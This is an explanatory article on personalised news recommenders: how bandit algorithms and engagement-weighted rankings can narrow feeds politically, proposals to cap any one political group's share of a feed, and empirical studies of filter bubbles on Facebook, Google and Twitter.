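# Caps on political groups in personalised news recommendation: what they leave personal, and what they do to filter bubbles and polarisation

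## What are personalised news feeds, filter bubbles and polarisation?

A personalised news feed is a list of articles or posts that software selects and orders separately for each reader. The software, usually called a recommender, uses data about the reader, such as past clicks, location or the accounts the reader follows. News sites, search engines and social media platforms all run recommenders. Since about 2011 critics have argued that these systems can leave a reader seeing only one side of politics, and since about 2017 computer scientists have worked on a remedy that limits how much of a feed one side may fill. People on both sides of that debate use the words "group", "bubble" and "polarisation" in more than one sense, which causes much of the disagreement.

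### How a recommender fills a feed

News is hard to recommend. A film service can collect ratings of the same title for years, but Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* that a news publisher's stock changes all the time, most articles have a short life, and readers' interests shift with the hour and the day of the week. The recommender therefore estimates, for each article that could go into a slot, the chance that this particular reader will click, and it favours the articles with the best chances. Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization*, treat an entire feed as this single choice, repeated while the reader scrolls.

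Large platforms run more elaborate versions. In the notes to the published code of its For You feed, X (2026) describes a model that uses a reader's history of likes, replies and shares to predict the probability of fifteen actions for each candidate post, including likes, clicks, blocks and reports. The feed shows the posts with the highest weighted sum of these probabilities, with negative weights for actions such as blocking. The marketing trade site PPC Land (2026) noted that the code X released in January 2026 left out the weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much a reply counts relative to a click. Meta describes a similar system for Facebook, which orders posts by a relevance score based partly on predicted comments and predicted answers to a survey question about whether a post was "worth your time".

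X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates. A later step adds variety by lowering the scores of authors who appear repeatedly. The notes list no comparable step for political leaning.

Whether people click on an article depends on its position in the feed as well as on the article itself. In the experiment behind *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026), articles at the top of a list drew 17.8% of clicks and articles at the bottom 7.8%. Displayed like counts made a bigger difference, with 21% of clicks going to articles with the highest counts and 7.2% to those with the lowest. The number of articles from each party in a feed is therefore only a rough guide to what a reader ends up reading.

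### Learning from clicks: the bandit algorithm

Predicting whether readers will click on an article takes data, and a new article has no clicks yet. A bandit algorithm gets round this by learning as it chooses. It tries an option, observes the reward (here, a click or no click), updates its estimate and chooses again. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) explains that the name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look identical but pay out at different rates. The gambler can find the best machine only by spending coins on the others.

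Suppose a news site can recommend two articles to a reader, Dana, one Democratic-leaning and one Republican-leaning, with each standing for a run of similar articles. Dana's true chance of clicking is 30% for the Democratic-leaning article and 20% for the other. The recommender starts without these figures and shows each article ten times. Dana clicks three times on the first and twice on the second, which gives estimates of 30% and 20%, so the recommender shows the Democratic-leaning article next. Dana ignores it, and its estimate drops to 3 in 11, or about 27%. That is still the higher estimate, so the recommender shows the same article again.

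*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010), early work on news at Yahoo, stressed that the algorithm gets no feedback about an article it did not show. If Dana had at first clicked on the Democratic-leaning article none of the three times it appeared, and on the Republican-leaning article one time in three, an algorithm that always picked the article with the higher estimated click rate would from then on show only the Republican-leaning one. That article's estimate would fall towards 0.2 but never reach zero, so the algorithm would never show the Democratic-leaning article again and never correct its mistaken estimate of zero, even though Dana in fact prefers that article.

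So a bandit algorithm keeps some slots for exploration. The simplest version, ε-greedy, picks the current favourite most of the time and, with a small probability ε, picks at random. With two articles and ε at 10%, the favourite gets 95% of the slots and the other article 5%, a ratio of nineteen to one, even though Dana prefers the favourite by only three to two. Over 1,000 slots she would click about 295 times, compared with 300 if the recommender always showed the better article and 250 if it always picked at random. The shortfall of five clicks from 300 is the *regret*, the reward that the algorithm loses by having to learn.

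Different readers prefer different articles, so a *contextual* bandit uses data about the reader to choose an article, and learns which kinds of article suit which kinds of reader. In 2010, Li and colleagues tested one on a log of more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page, and it drew 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that did not use data about the reader. The New York Times frequently uses a contextual bandit to rank a pool of stories for a smaller number of slots on its home page, according to its own description, which Nieman Lab carried in October 2024. Editors pick some of those pools by hand, and the New York Times also tells its readers that it aims to offer "a shared news judgment" on the day's most important news. Personalisation determines only part of that page, but nearly all of X's For You feed.

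### Content groups and reader groups

A *content group* is a set of articles with the same political label, such as Republican-leaning, Democratic-leaning or neutral. A *reader group* is a set of readers with similar politics. The two are easy to confuse in the literature.

For Celis and colleagues, "groups" are groups of content. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025) use the word for groups of people (left, centre and right readers), each with a separate ranking. A larger left group therefore means more left-leaning articles in feeds in the first sense, and more left-leaning readers in the second. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, place both articles and readers on one scale, from −2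 for extreme liberal to +2 for extreme conservative. Each article is scored using the ratings site AllSides. Each reader has eleven scores, one for each topic in a questionnaire, and so may be a +2 on taxes and a −1 on abortion. The distinction is also blurred in the history of the proposal, because Celis and Vishnoi (2017), in *Fair Personalization*, the forerunner of the 2018 paper, wrote of sensitive attributes of *users*, while the 2018 paper refers to sensitive types of *content*.

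The confusion matters when someone writes a rule. If a second reader, Rob, has tastes opposite to Dana's and a feed that is 95% Republican-leaning, their combined recommendations split evenly between the parties. A regulator who checked whether each content group got a fair share of the platform's total output would find nothing wrong, although neither reader sees much of the other side. To catch the problem, the rule has to apply to each reader's feed separately.

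The two approaches also differ in practice. A limit on content groups requires someone to label articles, but not to label Dana a Democrat, because the same limit can apply to every reader whatever their politics. A rule about reader groups, such as one requiring Democrats and Republicans to see similar feeds, cannot work until the platform has sorted its readers by party, which many of them would presumably resent. Celis and colleagues acknowledge that it is slightly odd to pursue fairness towards readers by restricting the selection of articles.

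### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

The activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble". In the March 2011 talk *Beware online "filter bubbles"*, Pariser described a Facebook feed from which conservative friends had vanished. Pariser, a progressive, had made a point of keeping up with conservatives but had clicked more often on links from liberal friends, and Facebook's software had filtered the feed based on those clicks. Pariser also described two friends who searched Google for "Egypt" during the protests there. One got a first page full of results about the protests, while the other's first page didn't mention them. In the book *The Filter Bubble*, published that May, Pariser (2011) traced the shift towards personalisation to December 2009, when Google began to customise search results for each user.

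Pariser claims that personalisation gives each person a separate and narrower supply of information, without the person choosing this or even knowing about it. As he put it in the talk, "You don't decide what gets in", and you do not see what the filter has left out. His evidence, one man's feed and two screenshots, is thin. It shows that results differed between people, but not how often this happens or whether politics had anything to do with the Egypt case. Pariser was also worried about more than party politics. In an interview on the day the book came out, The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he complains as much that gossip crowds out news about Afghanistan, because the things people click on differ from the things they need to know. A recommender could balance left and right perfectly and still have this problem. The narrower, political sense of the term is the relevant one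 for caps. In that sense, a filter bubble is a feed that personalisation has narrowed to content the reader already favours.

An *echo chamber* is a broader concept than a filter bubble. The Reuters Institute's 2022 literature review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, adopts a 2008 definition of an echo chamber as a "bounded, enclosed media space" that can amplify the messages inside it and shield them from rebuttal. The definition doesn't specify a cause, so people can create an echo chamber themselves, without an algorithm, by subscribing to one partisan newspaper and watching one partisan channel. The review uses "filter bubble" only for an echo chamber that ranking algorithms produce without any active choice by the reader. It also says that data from a single platform cannot reveal an echo chamber, since somebody who follows only partisans on Twitter may watch the BBC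 every evening.

That distinction matters because a cap on a recommender changes only that recommender's feed, and not a reader's own choices, such as a newspaper subscription. But choice and algorithm are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Pariser, for example, chose to click on the liberal links but never chose to lose the conservative ones. Kapoor, Keswani and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization*, built a small news search site that worked the same way. Its software took every click on a liberal article as a sign that the user wanted more of the same, and raised the liberal share in the next round. Whether a click expresses such a wish is debatable. A reader who opens one article has hardly asked for a feed full of similar ones, and Pariser called what people are willing to "Like" a poor proxy for what they would want to see.

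### Three things called polarisation

People fear filter bubbles mostly because they expect them to polarise the public. The word covers at least three different gaps.

*Exposure polarisation* is the gap between what readers of opposite politics are shown or click on. D'Ignazi and colleagues measure it from clicks, with each article positioned on a scale from −2 (extreme left) to +2 (extreme right). They take the average position of the articles that right-wing readers click on and subtract the average for left-wing readers. *Ideological polarisation* is how much people disagree about policy on issues such as taxes, abortion and immigration. *Affective polarisation* is the gap between a person's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one. People can agree on policy and still detest each other's party, so the two can move separately. The Reuters Institute's review reports that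 ideological polarisation has declined over the long run in many countries, while affective polarisation has risen in some of them.

Dana and Rob show how the first gap can narrow while the others stay the same. Each Democratic-leaning article scores −1 and each Republican-leaning article scores +1. When their feeds are 95% one-sided, Dana's average is −0.9 and Rob's is +0.9, a gap of 1.8. If a cap limits either side to 75% of a feed, the averages become −0.5 and +0.5, and the gap falls to 1.0 whatever the two readers think.

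The gap in what Dana and Rob click on shrinks less than the gap in what they see. If they keep their old habits, clicking on 30% of the friendly articles they see and 20% of the unfriendly ones, the click gap falls from about 1.9 to about 1.3.

Suppose also that Dana rates a tax rise 8 out of 10 and Rob rates it 3, and that each gives their own party 80 degrees of warmth out of 100 and the other party 20. The calculation does not involve these numbers. Dana may scroll past the extra Republican-leaning articles, read them and feel no different, become angrier, or change her mind. Finding out which happens would require surveying readers before and after they see the articles. D'Ignazi and colleagues say that their study measured consumption and did not assess lasting changes of opinion or feeling.

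In 2018, Celis and colleagues proposed acting directly on exposure by capping the share of each reader's recommendations that any one content group may supply, for instance at 75%. Below that cap, the recommender still personalises how much of each group a reader gets and which articles it picks from the group.

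## Why does a personalised feed drift towards one political side?

A feed can fill up with one side's articles without anyone planning it. This happens if the reader clicks on that side even slightly more often and the software always picks the article most likely to be clicked. On platforms that rank by popularity, other readers' clicks add to the effect because they determine which articles reach the top of the list.

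### A small preference and a one-sided feed

Maya is less partisan than Dana. She clicks on 30% of the Democratic-leaning articles she sees and on 25% of the Republican-leaning ones. If a share p of her feed is Democratic-leaning and the rest is Republican-leaning, the expected number of clicks per slot is

0.30p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.05p

This grows as p increases, so the policy that gets the most clicks sets p at 1 and shows Maya nothing from the Republican side. It would do the same if the gap in click rates were only a tenth of a percentage point. Over 100 slots, a one-sided feed gets only 2.5 more clicks than an evenly split one (30 compared with 27.5). Maya's clicks on the evenly split feed would divide about 55 to 45, so the recommender turns a mild lean into a completely one-sided feed.

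A standard bandit algorithm ends up always showing each type of reader the option with the best expected reward, and therefore a single content group. This is a mathematical property of the algorithm. Celis and colleagues hypothesise that it also explains why real feeds tilt towards one kind of content.

The algorithm has to estimate Maya's click rates for the two sides, and it takes a long time to distinguish them. After it has shown her 100 articles from each side, there is still roughly a one-in-five chance that the Republican-leaning ones have drawn more clicks, in which case her feed may lean the wrong way for a while. It takes about 640 showings of each for the expected gap between the two estimates to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck. A recommender that pools the clicks of similar readers reaches that threshold sooner. Exploration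 also keeps a small share of the slots for the side with the lower estimated click rate, 5% in Dana's case.

The calculation also treats all articles from one side as interchangeable, which they are not. Suppose Maya's click rates for individual articles follow a bell curve around 30% for Democratic-leaning articles and 25% for Republican-leaning ones, each with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and both sides publish equally many articles. Some Republican-leaning articles now appeal to her more than most Democratic-leaning ones do. If the recommender ranks articles by their true click rates and shows her the top tenth, about 71% of her feed is Democratic-leaning. If it shows her only the top hundredth, the share is about 80%. So a real feed need not end up at 100 to 0, but it becomes more lopsided as the recommender becomes more selective, and a large platform has far more candidate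 articles than slots.

So far, Maya's tastes have stayed fixed. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a reader whose interest in an item rises a little with each click and falls each time the reader passes it over. The recommender showed five items at a time. Two standard bandit algorithms quickly narrowed their choice to the five items whose appeal grew fastest, while random selection did not. A larger pool of items slowed the narrowing, because the bandits had more to explore. Jiang and colleagues also argue that a steady supply of new items can prevent it, because no item then has to be shown repeatedly. A news site has a steady supply of new articles, but an "item" in the model can also be a whole category, such as a political side. New articles will come from the same sides as before, so the feed could still narrow to one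 of them.

### Ranking by what similar readers click

In the bandit example, Maya's feed depended only on her own clicks. Many platforms also rank articles higher when other people like them, so one reader's behaviour affects what others see. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the general feedback loop, in which what the system shows people affects what they click on, and the system then uses those clicks to choose what to show next.

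D'Ignazi and colleagues built a model of this circle and then tested it on people. Readers arrive one at a time, see a ranked list of N articles and click on one. Articles and readers both have a position on the left–right scale from −2 to +2. The chance that a reader clicks on a given article is proportional to the product of two numbers:

β^(N − r) × C

Here r is the article's rank, with 1 at the top. Each step up the list multiplies the article's chance of being clicked by β, so readers favour the top of the list when β is above 1. C is the probability that a reader with a given position clicks an article with a given position when rank has no effect. After clicking, the reader may like or share the article, with a probability that also depends on both positions.

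The ranking algorithm keeps a score for every article and puts the highest scores at the top. It can keep separate scores for three reader groups (left, centre and right), and two settings determine how the scores grow:

- The personalisation weight λ runs from 0 to 1. A click adds 1 point to the article's score in the reader's own group and 1 − λ points in the other two groups. At λ = 0 everyone sees the same ranking. At λ = 1 each group has its own ranking, and the other groups' clicks have no effect on it.
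- The engagement reward η is 0 or more. If the reader also likes or shares the article, the algorithm multiplies those points by 1 + η. At η = 0 only clicks count, and at η = 100 one share is worth 101 plain clicks.

Suppose a left-wing reader shares an article when λ is 1 and η is 100. The article gains 101 points in the left ranking and none in the others. The next left-wing reader sees it higher up, is more likely to click on it simply because of its position, and may push it higher still. In a single ranking for all readers, right-wing readers would also push up other articles, which would partly offset this effect.

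*Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (2018) used an earlier weight similar to λ in a model of search engines, where clicks from different groups could count differently towards a person's results. The reward η gives more influence to readers who like and share a lot, which a purely personal bandit does not do. If those readers have unusual politics, the articles at the top of the list will be politically unusual too.

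### What people clicked on in the experiments

For their first experiment, in May and June 2025, D'Ignazi and colleagues recruited 432 US residents, balanced by gender and party. Each participant covered four topics: gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. For each topic, they stated their own position and then saw ten articles about a single event, two from each of the five positions. Each headline carried a left, centre or right label. Participants had to click on exactly one article, and after seeing it they reported whether they would like it, share it, do both or do neither on social media. The order of the articles was random and clicks did not change it, so the researchers could measure the model's components separately.

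The position bias β was 1.09, which makes the top article about 2.2 times as likely to be clicked as the bottom one, nine steps below. Participants also preferred their own side. With five political positions, 20% of clicks would go to articles matching the reader's position by chance. Centrists chose matching articles about twice as often as chance, and people at either extreme about 1.5 times as often. Moderates on the left and right showed a weaker preference.

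After clicking on an article, about 50% of extreme-left and 47% of extreme-right participants said they would like or share it, compared with 30–40% of everyone else. A large η turns this modest difference into a large gap in points. If 20 extreme readers click on an extreme article and 20 centrists click on a centrist one, the articles tie on clicks. If half of the extreme readers and 35% of the centrists then share their article, and η is 100, the extreme article gets 1,020 points and the centrist one 720.

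In the second experiment, the researchers let the rankings change in response to participants' behaviour. They recruited 1,534 people for the same four tasks and compared two algorithms. One gave everyone the same ranking and counted only clicks (λ = 0, η = 0). The other gave each reader group its own ranking and weighted likes and shares heavily (λ = 1, η = 100). For each topic and algorithm, they ran three independent histories, 24 in all, each starting from a random order and evolving over about 253 participants. They discarded roughly the first 50 clicks of each history, when the starting order still affected the rankings.

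Under the second algorithm, left-wing and right-wing participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more. Most of this came at the expense of centrist articles, which lost 15–20%. Centrist participants did not change significantly. The average rank of each kind of article (1 is the top of the list, and 5.5 is what a random order would give) shows what the algorithm had done:

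| Ranking | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all, clicks only | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Left readers' own, likes and shares rewarded | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Centre readers' own, likes and shares rewarded | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Right readers' own, likes and shares rewarded | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

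Centrist articles easily topped the shared ranking, presumably because readers on both sides would accept them. Right-leaning articles sat near the bottom, consistent with the slight left lean of participants in the first experiment. Giving each side its own ranking therefore changed the order most for right-wing readers, for whom extreme right-wing articles rose from position 7.7 to 3.2. The estimated position bias implies that a rise of that size makes an article about 1.5 times as likely to be clicked, before accounting for the reader's taste. The order changed less for left-wing readers, and moderate articles stayed above extreme ones.

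The drift was entirely in the order of the articles. Every list held four left-leaning, four right-leaning and two centrist articles throughout, so a 75% cap on the whole list would have changed nothing. To prevent this drift, a cap would have to apply to the first few places, where readers click more.

### How much personalisation has to do with it

The second experiment changed λ and η together, so it shows that the combination shifted people's clicks, but not how much either would have done alone. D'Ignazi and colleagues acknowledge this. They fed the rates from the first experiment into their model and simulated all four combinations of the two settings 1,000 times each.

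In the simulations, separate rankings alone produced a wider gap between left-wing and right-wing clicks than rewarding likes and shares alone. Separate rankings also made clicks more extreme than the reward did on immigration and climate change, and at least about as extreme on the other topics. Using both together produced the widest gap and the most extreme clicks on every topic. The simulations matched the experiment reasonably well for the two combinations tested on people, which lends some support to the results for the other two. But nobody has tested those other two on people, and the claim that personalisation is the main driver of polarised clicking depends on them.

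If the gap comes mostly from λ, a cap on how far feeds may differ politically addresses its main cause. If it comes mostly from η, a platform could reduce it more by giving less weight to shares, without labelling any articles.

In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026) find a similar difference between the effects of η and λ in a mathematical model. The model assumes that people want the truth about some question but click more readily on news that agrees with what they already believe. They like or share only articles close to their own view, and people with extreme views do so most. When the ranking counts clicks alone, the articles people read cluster around the truth. As η rises, extreme articles rank higher and readership splits towards the two extremes, so the news people read becomes less accurate and more divided. Raising λ divides readers further but leaves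 the average accuracy of what they read unchanged. Both changes increase engagement, which gives a platform a commercial reason to make them. Germano and Gómez also worked on the experiments, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

In the best-known real case, Facebook began in 2018 to give more weight to comments, shares and reactions, which corresponds to a higher η. Germano and colleagues note that the same update also made rankings more personalised, so this case does not separate the two causes either.

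The evidence for the combined effect is also weaker than D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest when they write in their abstract that these conditions "inevitably" drive users towards more extreme and polarised news. In their experiment, the gap between left-wing and right-wing clicks did not widen for gender policies, a topic on which people with extreme views had shown less taste for extreme articles. Clicks became more extreme on all four topics, but the increase for climate change was not statistically significant.

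The significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence because they treat every click as a separate observation. In fact, about 250 people clicked on the same evolving list, and each click affected what the next person saw, so an early run of clicks on one article can shape the list's whole history. If each history is counted as one observation, each topic has only three per algorithm, and a one-tailed rank test of three against three cannot give a p-value below 0.05, however large the difference. The broad agreement across topics is therefore better evidence than the result for any single topic.

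The setting was also artificial. Participants could not skip all ten articles, the political labels may have prompted them to pick a side, and they only said what they would like or share elsewhere. The reward of 100 was also an extreme value, and the study measured clicks, not opinions. The effect may be stronger or weaker on real platforms.

### When the recommender misjudges the reader

A feed can also drift because the software misjudges the reader's preferences. Maya and the participants above preferred the side that their feeds came to favour, but many people don't favour a single side. In *The Interaction between Political Typology and Filter Bubbles in News Recommendation Algorithms*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2021) simulated what happens to these readers.

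The simulation used 40,000 real articles on 14 topics, with equal numbers from each of five political positions. It had 100 artificial readers for each of nine political types that the Pew Research Center had found in surveys of Americans, and their preferences never changed. After 700 articles to start the system off, each reader received 1,000 recommendations one at a time, and the recommender updated after every response. One recommender learned from the words in the articles a reader had liked. Another used collaborative filtering, which suggests what readers with similar histories have liked. For comparison, an "oracle" recommender had access to every reader's true preferences.

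Readers with strong, consistent views got one-sided feeds and clicked a lot. "Country first conservatives", for example, clicked on more than 60% of their recommendations, which had an average position close to +1, or moderately conservative. The oracle's feeds got even more clicks and were more extreme and more uniform. As the arithmetic for Maya suggests, a more accurate recommender would make these readers' feeds even more one-sided.

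Readers with mixed views fared differently. The type that Pew calls "devout and diverse" leans right on abortion, immigration and taxes but left on race, welfare and health care. Both recommenders gave these readers too few left-leaning articles on the topics where they leaned left. The word-based recommender went wrong because of shared vocabulary. The word "baby" is typical of right-leaning articles on both abortion and health care, so a reader who clicked on conservative articles about abortion began to get conservative articles about health care. Collaborative filtering grouped these readers with consistent conservatives, who outnumbered them, and recommended what the conservatives liked. The oracle made neither error, so the drift came from mistakes in learning these readers' preferences rather than from the preferences themselves.

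The word-based recommender was simple even for 2021, and software that handles language better would presumably make the "baby" mistake less often. But the error in collaborative filtering has nothing to do with language and could persist in any system that infers one person's tastes from a larger group. For a reader with mixed views, a cap might therefore restore some articles they would have chosen, as well as force unwanted ones on them. But a cap that counts only left and right ignores topics, so a feed could meet it with left-leaning articles on abortion, which a devout and diverse reader does not want, as easily as with the missing ones on health care.

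Zhang, Zhu and Caverlee (2023), in *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation*, adapted this simulation so that each article a reader clicked on could strengthen the reader's taste for similar ones. They took 500 artificial readers of five types, served them five articles at a time over 40,000 visits, and retrained a collaborative-filtering recommender after every 200 visits. In one set of runs, they switched off the effect of clicks on taste, so the readers' preferences stayed fixed. Four of the five types still clicked on more extreme articles than they had when the articles were chosen at random. The exception was the "bystanders", who have only mild views. Someone who saw only the click records would have concluded that the readers of the other four types were becoming radical, although their views had not changed.

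## How common are filter bubbles in news feeds?

On Facebook in 2020, about one US user in five got more than three quarters of their feed from sources on their own political side. Most users got a mixture, with far more from their own side than from the other. It is harder to say how much of this imbalance the ranking algorithm caused, because people also choose their friends, the pages they follow and the links they click.

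### What Facebook users saw in 2020

The most complete count comes from *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), which analysed what appeared in the feeds of US adults between 26 June and 23 September 2020, before that year's US election. About 231 million people in the US used Facebook every month at the time. Academics and Meta staff did the work together, and the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

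The researchers counted views of posts and sorted the posts by source, not content. A Facebook classifier gave each user a score from 0 (left) to 1 (right). The score for a page or group was the average for its followers or members and the people who shared its posts. Friends, pages and groups at 0.4 or below counted as liberal, those at 0.6 or above as conservative, and those in between as neither. Readers above 0.5 counted as conservative and all other readers as liberal.

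If Maya's score is 0.45, for example, she counts as a liberal. For her, a friend at 0.3 is a like-minded source, and a hunting page at 0.7 is cross-cutting, even if it never posts about politics. A gardening group at 0.5 is neither.

By this measure, the median user got 50.4% of their feed from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. The figures for people who used Facebook every day were almost the same, at 53% and 14%. Users differed a great deal from one another:

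| Share of feed from like-minded sources | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Over 75% | 20.6% |
| 50–75% | 30.6% |
| 25–50% | 25.6% |
| Under 25% | 23.1% |

Slightly more users got less than a quarter of their feed from their own side than got more than three quarters from it. But only 32.2% got at least a quarter of their feed from the other side. Many feeds therefore had little from opposing sources even though like-minded sources didn't dominate them.

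Most of these posts had nothing to do with public affairs. News made up a median of 6.7% of what people saw, and posts about politics made up 6.9%. In an experiment that Nyhan and colleagues ran that autumn, the control group saw an average of 267 posts a day. In a feed of that size, 6.7% is about 18 news posts. For the median user, 47% of news views came from like-minded sources, which would be eight or nine of the 18.

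Politics makes up a larger share of the posts available to people than of the posts they see. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected the lists of public pages and groups that 1,115 US users followed, and used language models to classify posts from 2012 to 2023 in a sample of those sources. About 18% of the posts were political. This count includes posts that Facebook may never have shown to the users, which may explain part of the difference from 6.9%. Much of the political material came from pages and groups that were not about politics, so a count limited to openly political sources would miss it.

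### How many people a 75% cap would affect

A cap *binds* when it changes what a recommender shows. Based on figures from Nyhan and colleagues, a rule that no political side may supply more than 75% of a feed would bind for at least 20.6% of US Facebook users, roughly 48 million people. Most other users would notice no difference.

That estimate depends on which posts the cap covers. A cap on political posts alone would affect 29% of users, because political posts came from like-minded sources more often than other posts did. For news posts alone, the figure is again 20.6%.

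How the rule treats neutral sources matters more. The 75% in these figures is a share of everything in the feed, including posts from sources that are neither liberal nor conservative. If the rule counted only posts from liberal and conservative sources, a user with the median amount from each side would get about 77% of those posts from their own side (50.4 out of 65.1), so the cap might limit the feeds of roughly half of all users. Nyhan and colleagues did not calculate this share, and medians are only a rough guide to it.

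The counting period also matters. Nyhan and colleagues added up three months of views. If 60% of a reader's feed comes from one side and the order is random, about one in six screens of ten posts will contain eight or more from that side. A cap on every screen would therefore sometimes take effect even for readers whose feeds are fairly mixed over three months.

### Counting sources and counting articles

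The cap proposed by Celis and colleagues sorts articles by content, whereas Nyhan and colleagues sorted sources by their audience. The two methods can give different answers because one newspaper may publish columnists from both sides. On Facebook, a Democrat may mostly see *New York Times* columns by Paul Krugman, who is on the left, while a Republican may mostly see those by Bret Stephens, who is conservative. A count by outlet would show no difference between the two readers' news.

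Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, measured how much political slant varies within and between news outlets. They trained a language model on 3,033 articles that raters had scored from −3 (very left-wing) to +3 (very right-wing). They then used it to score about a million articles on politics and public affairs that some 100 leading US outlets published in 2019. About 70% of the variation in slant was between articles from the same outlet, and the other 30% was between outlets.

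They combined these scores with Facebook's counts of views and clicks. The average article that Republicans clicked on was 0.78 points to the right of the average article that Democrats clicked on, which is 89% of the distance between the average *New York Times* article and the average Fox News article. When the researchers gave every article its outlet's average score instead, the gap shrank by about a third. Most earlier research, including a well-known 2016 study of online news consumption by Flaxman, Goel and Rao, relied on outlet scores, so it probably understated how divided news reading was.

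A cap on articles would not necessarily bind for more than one user in five. About 37% of the articles scored exactly zero, and a rule with a neutral group would put those on neither side. But strongly slanted articles are shared more widely. More than 40% of articles at least two points from the centre were publicly shared on Facebook 100 times or more, compared with 11% of centrist ones. Facebook released only totals for broad sets of users, so the data cannot show how many individuals passed 75%.

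### How much the algorithm adds

Before a Facebook user reads a political article, someone they are connected to has to share it, the ranking algorithm has to place it high enough to be seen, and the user has to click. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, were the first to measure these stages separately, following 10.1 million users over six months. They concluded that people's friendships and clicks filtered out more of the other side's news than the ranking algorithm did. The sample was a weakness, since it covered only the small minority of users who stated their politics on their profiles.

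González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Ideological Segregation In Exposure To Political News on Facebook*, used aggregated data on 208 million US users during the 2020 election to measure ideological segregation in political news. Their index runs from 0, when liberals and conservatives get their news from the same sources, to 1, when they have none in common. Segregation was already high in the news users could have seen, higher in what the algorithm showed them, and highest in what they engaged with. A substantial set of sources had an exclusively conservative audience, with no liberal equivalent.

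The increase at the ranking stage is disputed. Messing (2023), in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, points out that it appears when the index is calculated by website, but not when it is calculated by individual article or video. For example, left-wing users' friends might share left-wing YouTube videos while right-wing users' friends share right-wing ones. Their potential news looks mixed when counted by website, because both sides' friends share links to YouTube. If the algorithm then favours links to partisan news sites over links to YouTube, segregation by website rises, even though neither side sees less of the other side's material than before.

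Messing has an interest in the question, as a co-author of the 2015 paper and a former Facebook employee. But his argument is sound, and González-Bailón and colleagues also warn that counting by website understates segregation. Ranking still slightly increased segregation for links that users and pages had posted, but it reduced segregation for links posted in groups, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On average, Facebook's ranking seems to have added little to the political sorting of news in 2020. Most of the sorting was already in what people's friends, pages and groups had posted.

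The 2019 data are consistent with this. Braghieri and colleagues found that the gap between the articles Republicans and Democrats saw on Facebook was 83% as large as the gap between the articles they clicked on, so most of the division would have remained if everyone had clicked at random on what they saw. The researchers then estimated what people would have seen if their feeds had reflected only what their friends shared, without ranking or followed pages. They multiplied the political make-up of liberals' and conservatives' friendships, taken from the 2015 study, by the average slant of what each kind of friend shared. The resulting gap was at least 60% of the real one, so ranking and followed pages together could have added at most 40%. Braghieri and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it applies friendship data from 2014 to a feed from 2019.

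Google Search offers a useful comparison because people there ask for something specific. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, a study that *Nature* published the following year, persuaded volunteers to install a browser extension that saved the result pages they saw. It captured results for 276 people in 2018 and 459 in 2020. Participants stated their own party leaning. Each news site had a score from −1 to +1, depending on whether Democrats or Republicans shared it more on Twitter. The table gives the difference in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats:

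| News sites | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| In the Google results they saw | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| In the Google results they followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| In all their browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap in search results is about the size of the difference between the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*, while the gap in all browsing is closer to that between Fox News and Breitbart. Participants' search terms and demographics explained much of the small gap in results, which leaves little for Google's personalisation to explain. Each website has a single score, so none of these numbers reflect differences between articles on the same site.

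So on Google the main gap opened after people saw the results page, but on Facebook it opened before they clicked. This difference makes sense if a Facebook feed already reflects years of choices about friends and pages, while a Google search depends mostly on the words the person types.

Braghieri and colleagues also tracked how a panel of US adults reached news articles in late 2019. When people arrived through social media, Republicans' articles were on average 0.52 points to the right of Democrats'. The gap was 0.50 when they went straight to an outlet's homepage, which is statistically indistinguishable from the social media gap, and 0.10 when they used search engines. People who go directly to their favourite news sites can therefore end up about as far apart as people who rely on a feed. However, Republicans and Democrats who came through social media also read somewhat different articles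 within the same outlet, with a marginally significant gap of 0.12 points, compared with 0.01 for homepage visitors.

On Twitter, too, the accounts that a person followed affected the political slant of the feed far more than the ranking did. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, ran automated accounts during the November 2022 midterm elections and compared the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 18 of them. They scored each tweet's author from −1 (left) to +1 (right), based on whom that author retweeted. Following mostly right-leaning accounts instead of mostly left-leaning ones moved the average author's score by 1.54 points. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved it by 0.12. But the accounts never liked or shared a tweet, so the study could not detect a bubble that builds up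 through engagement.

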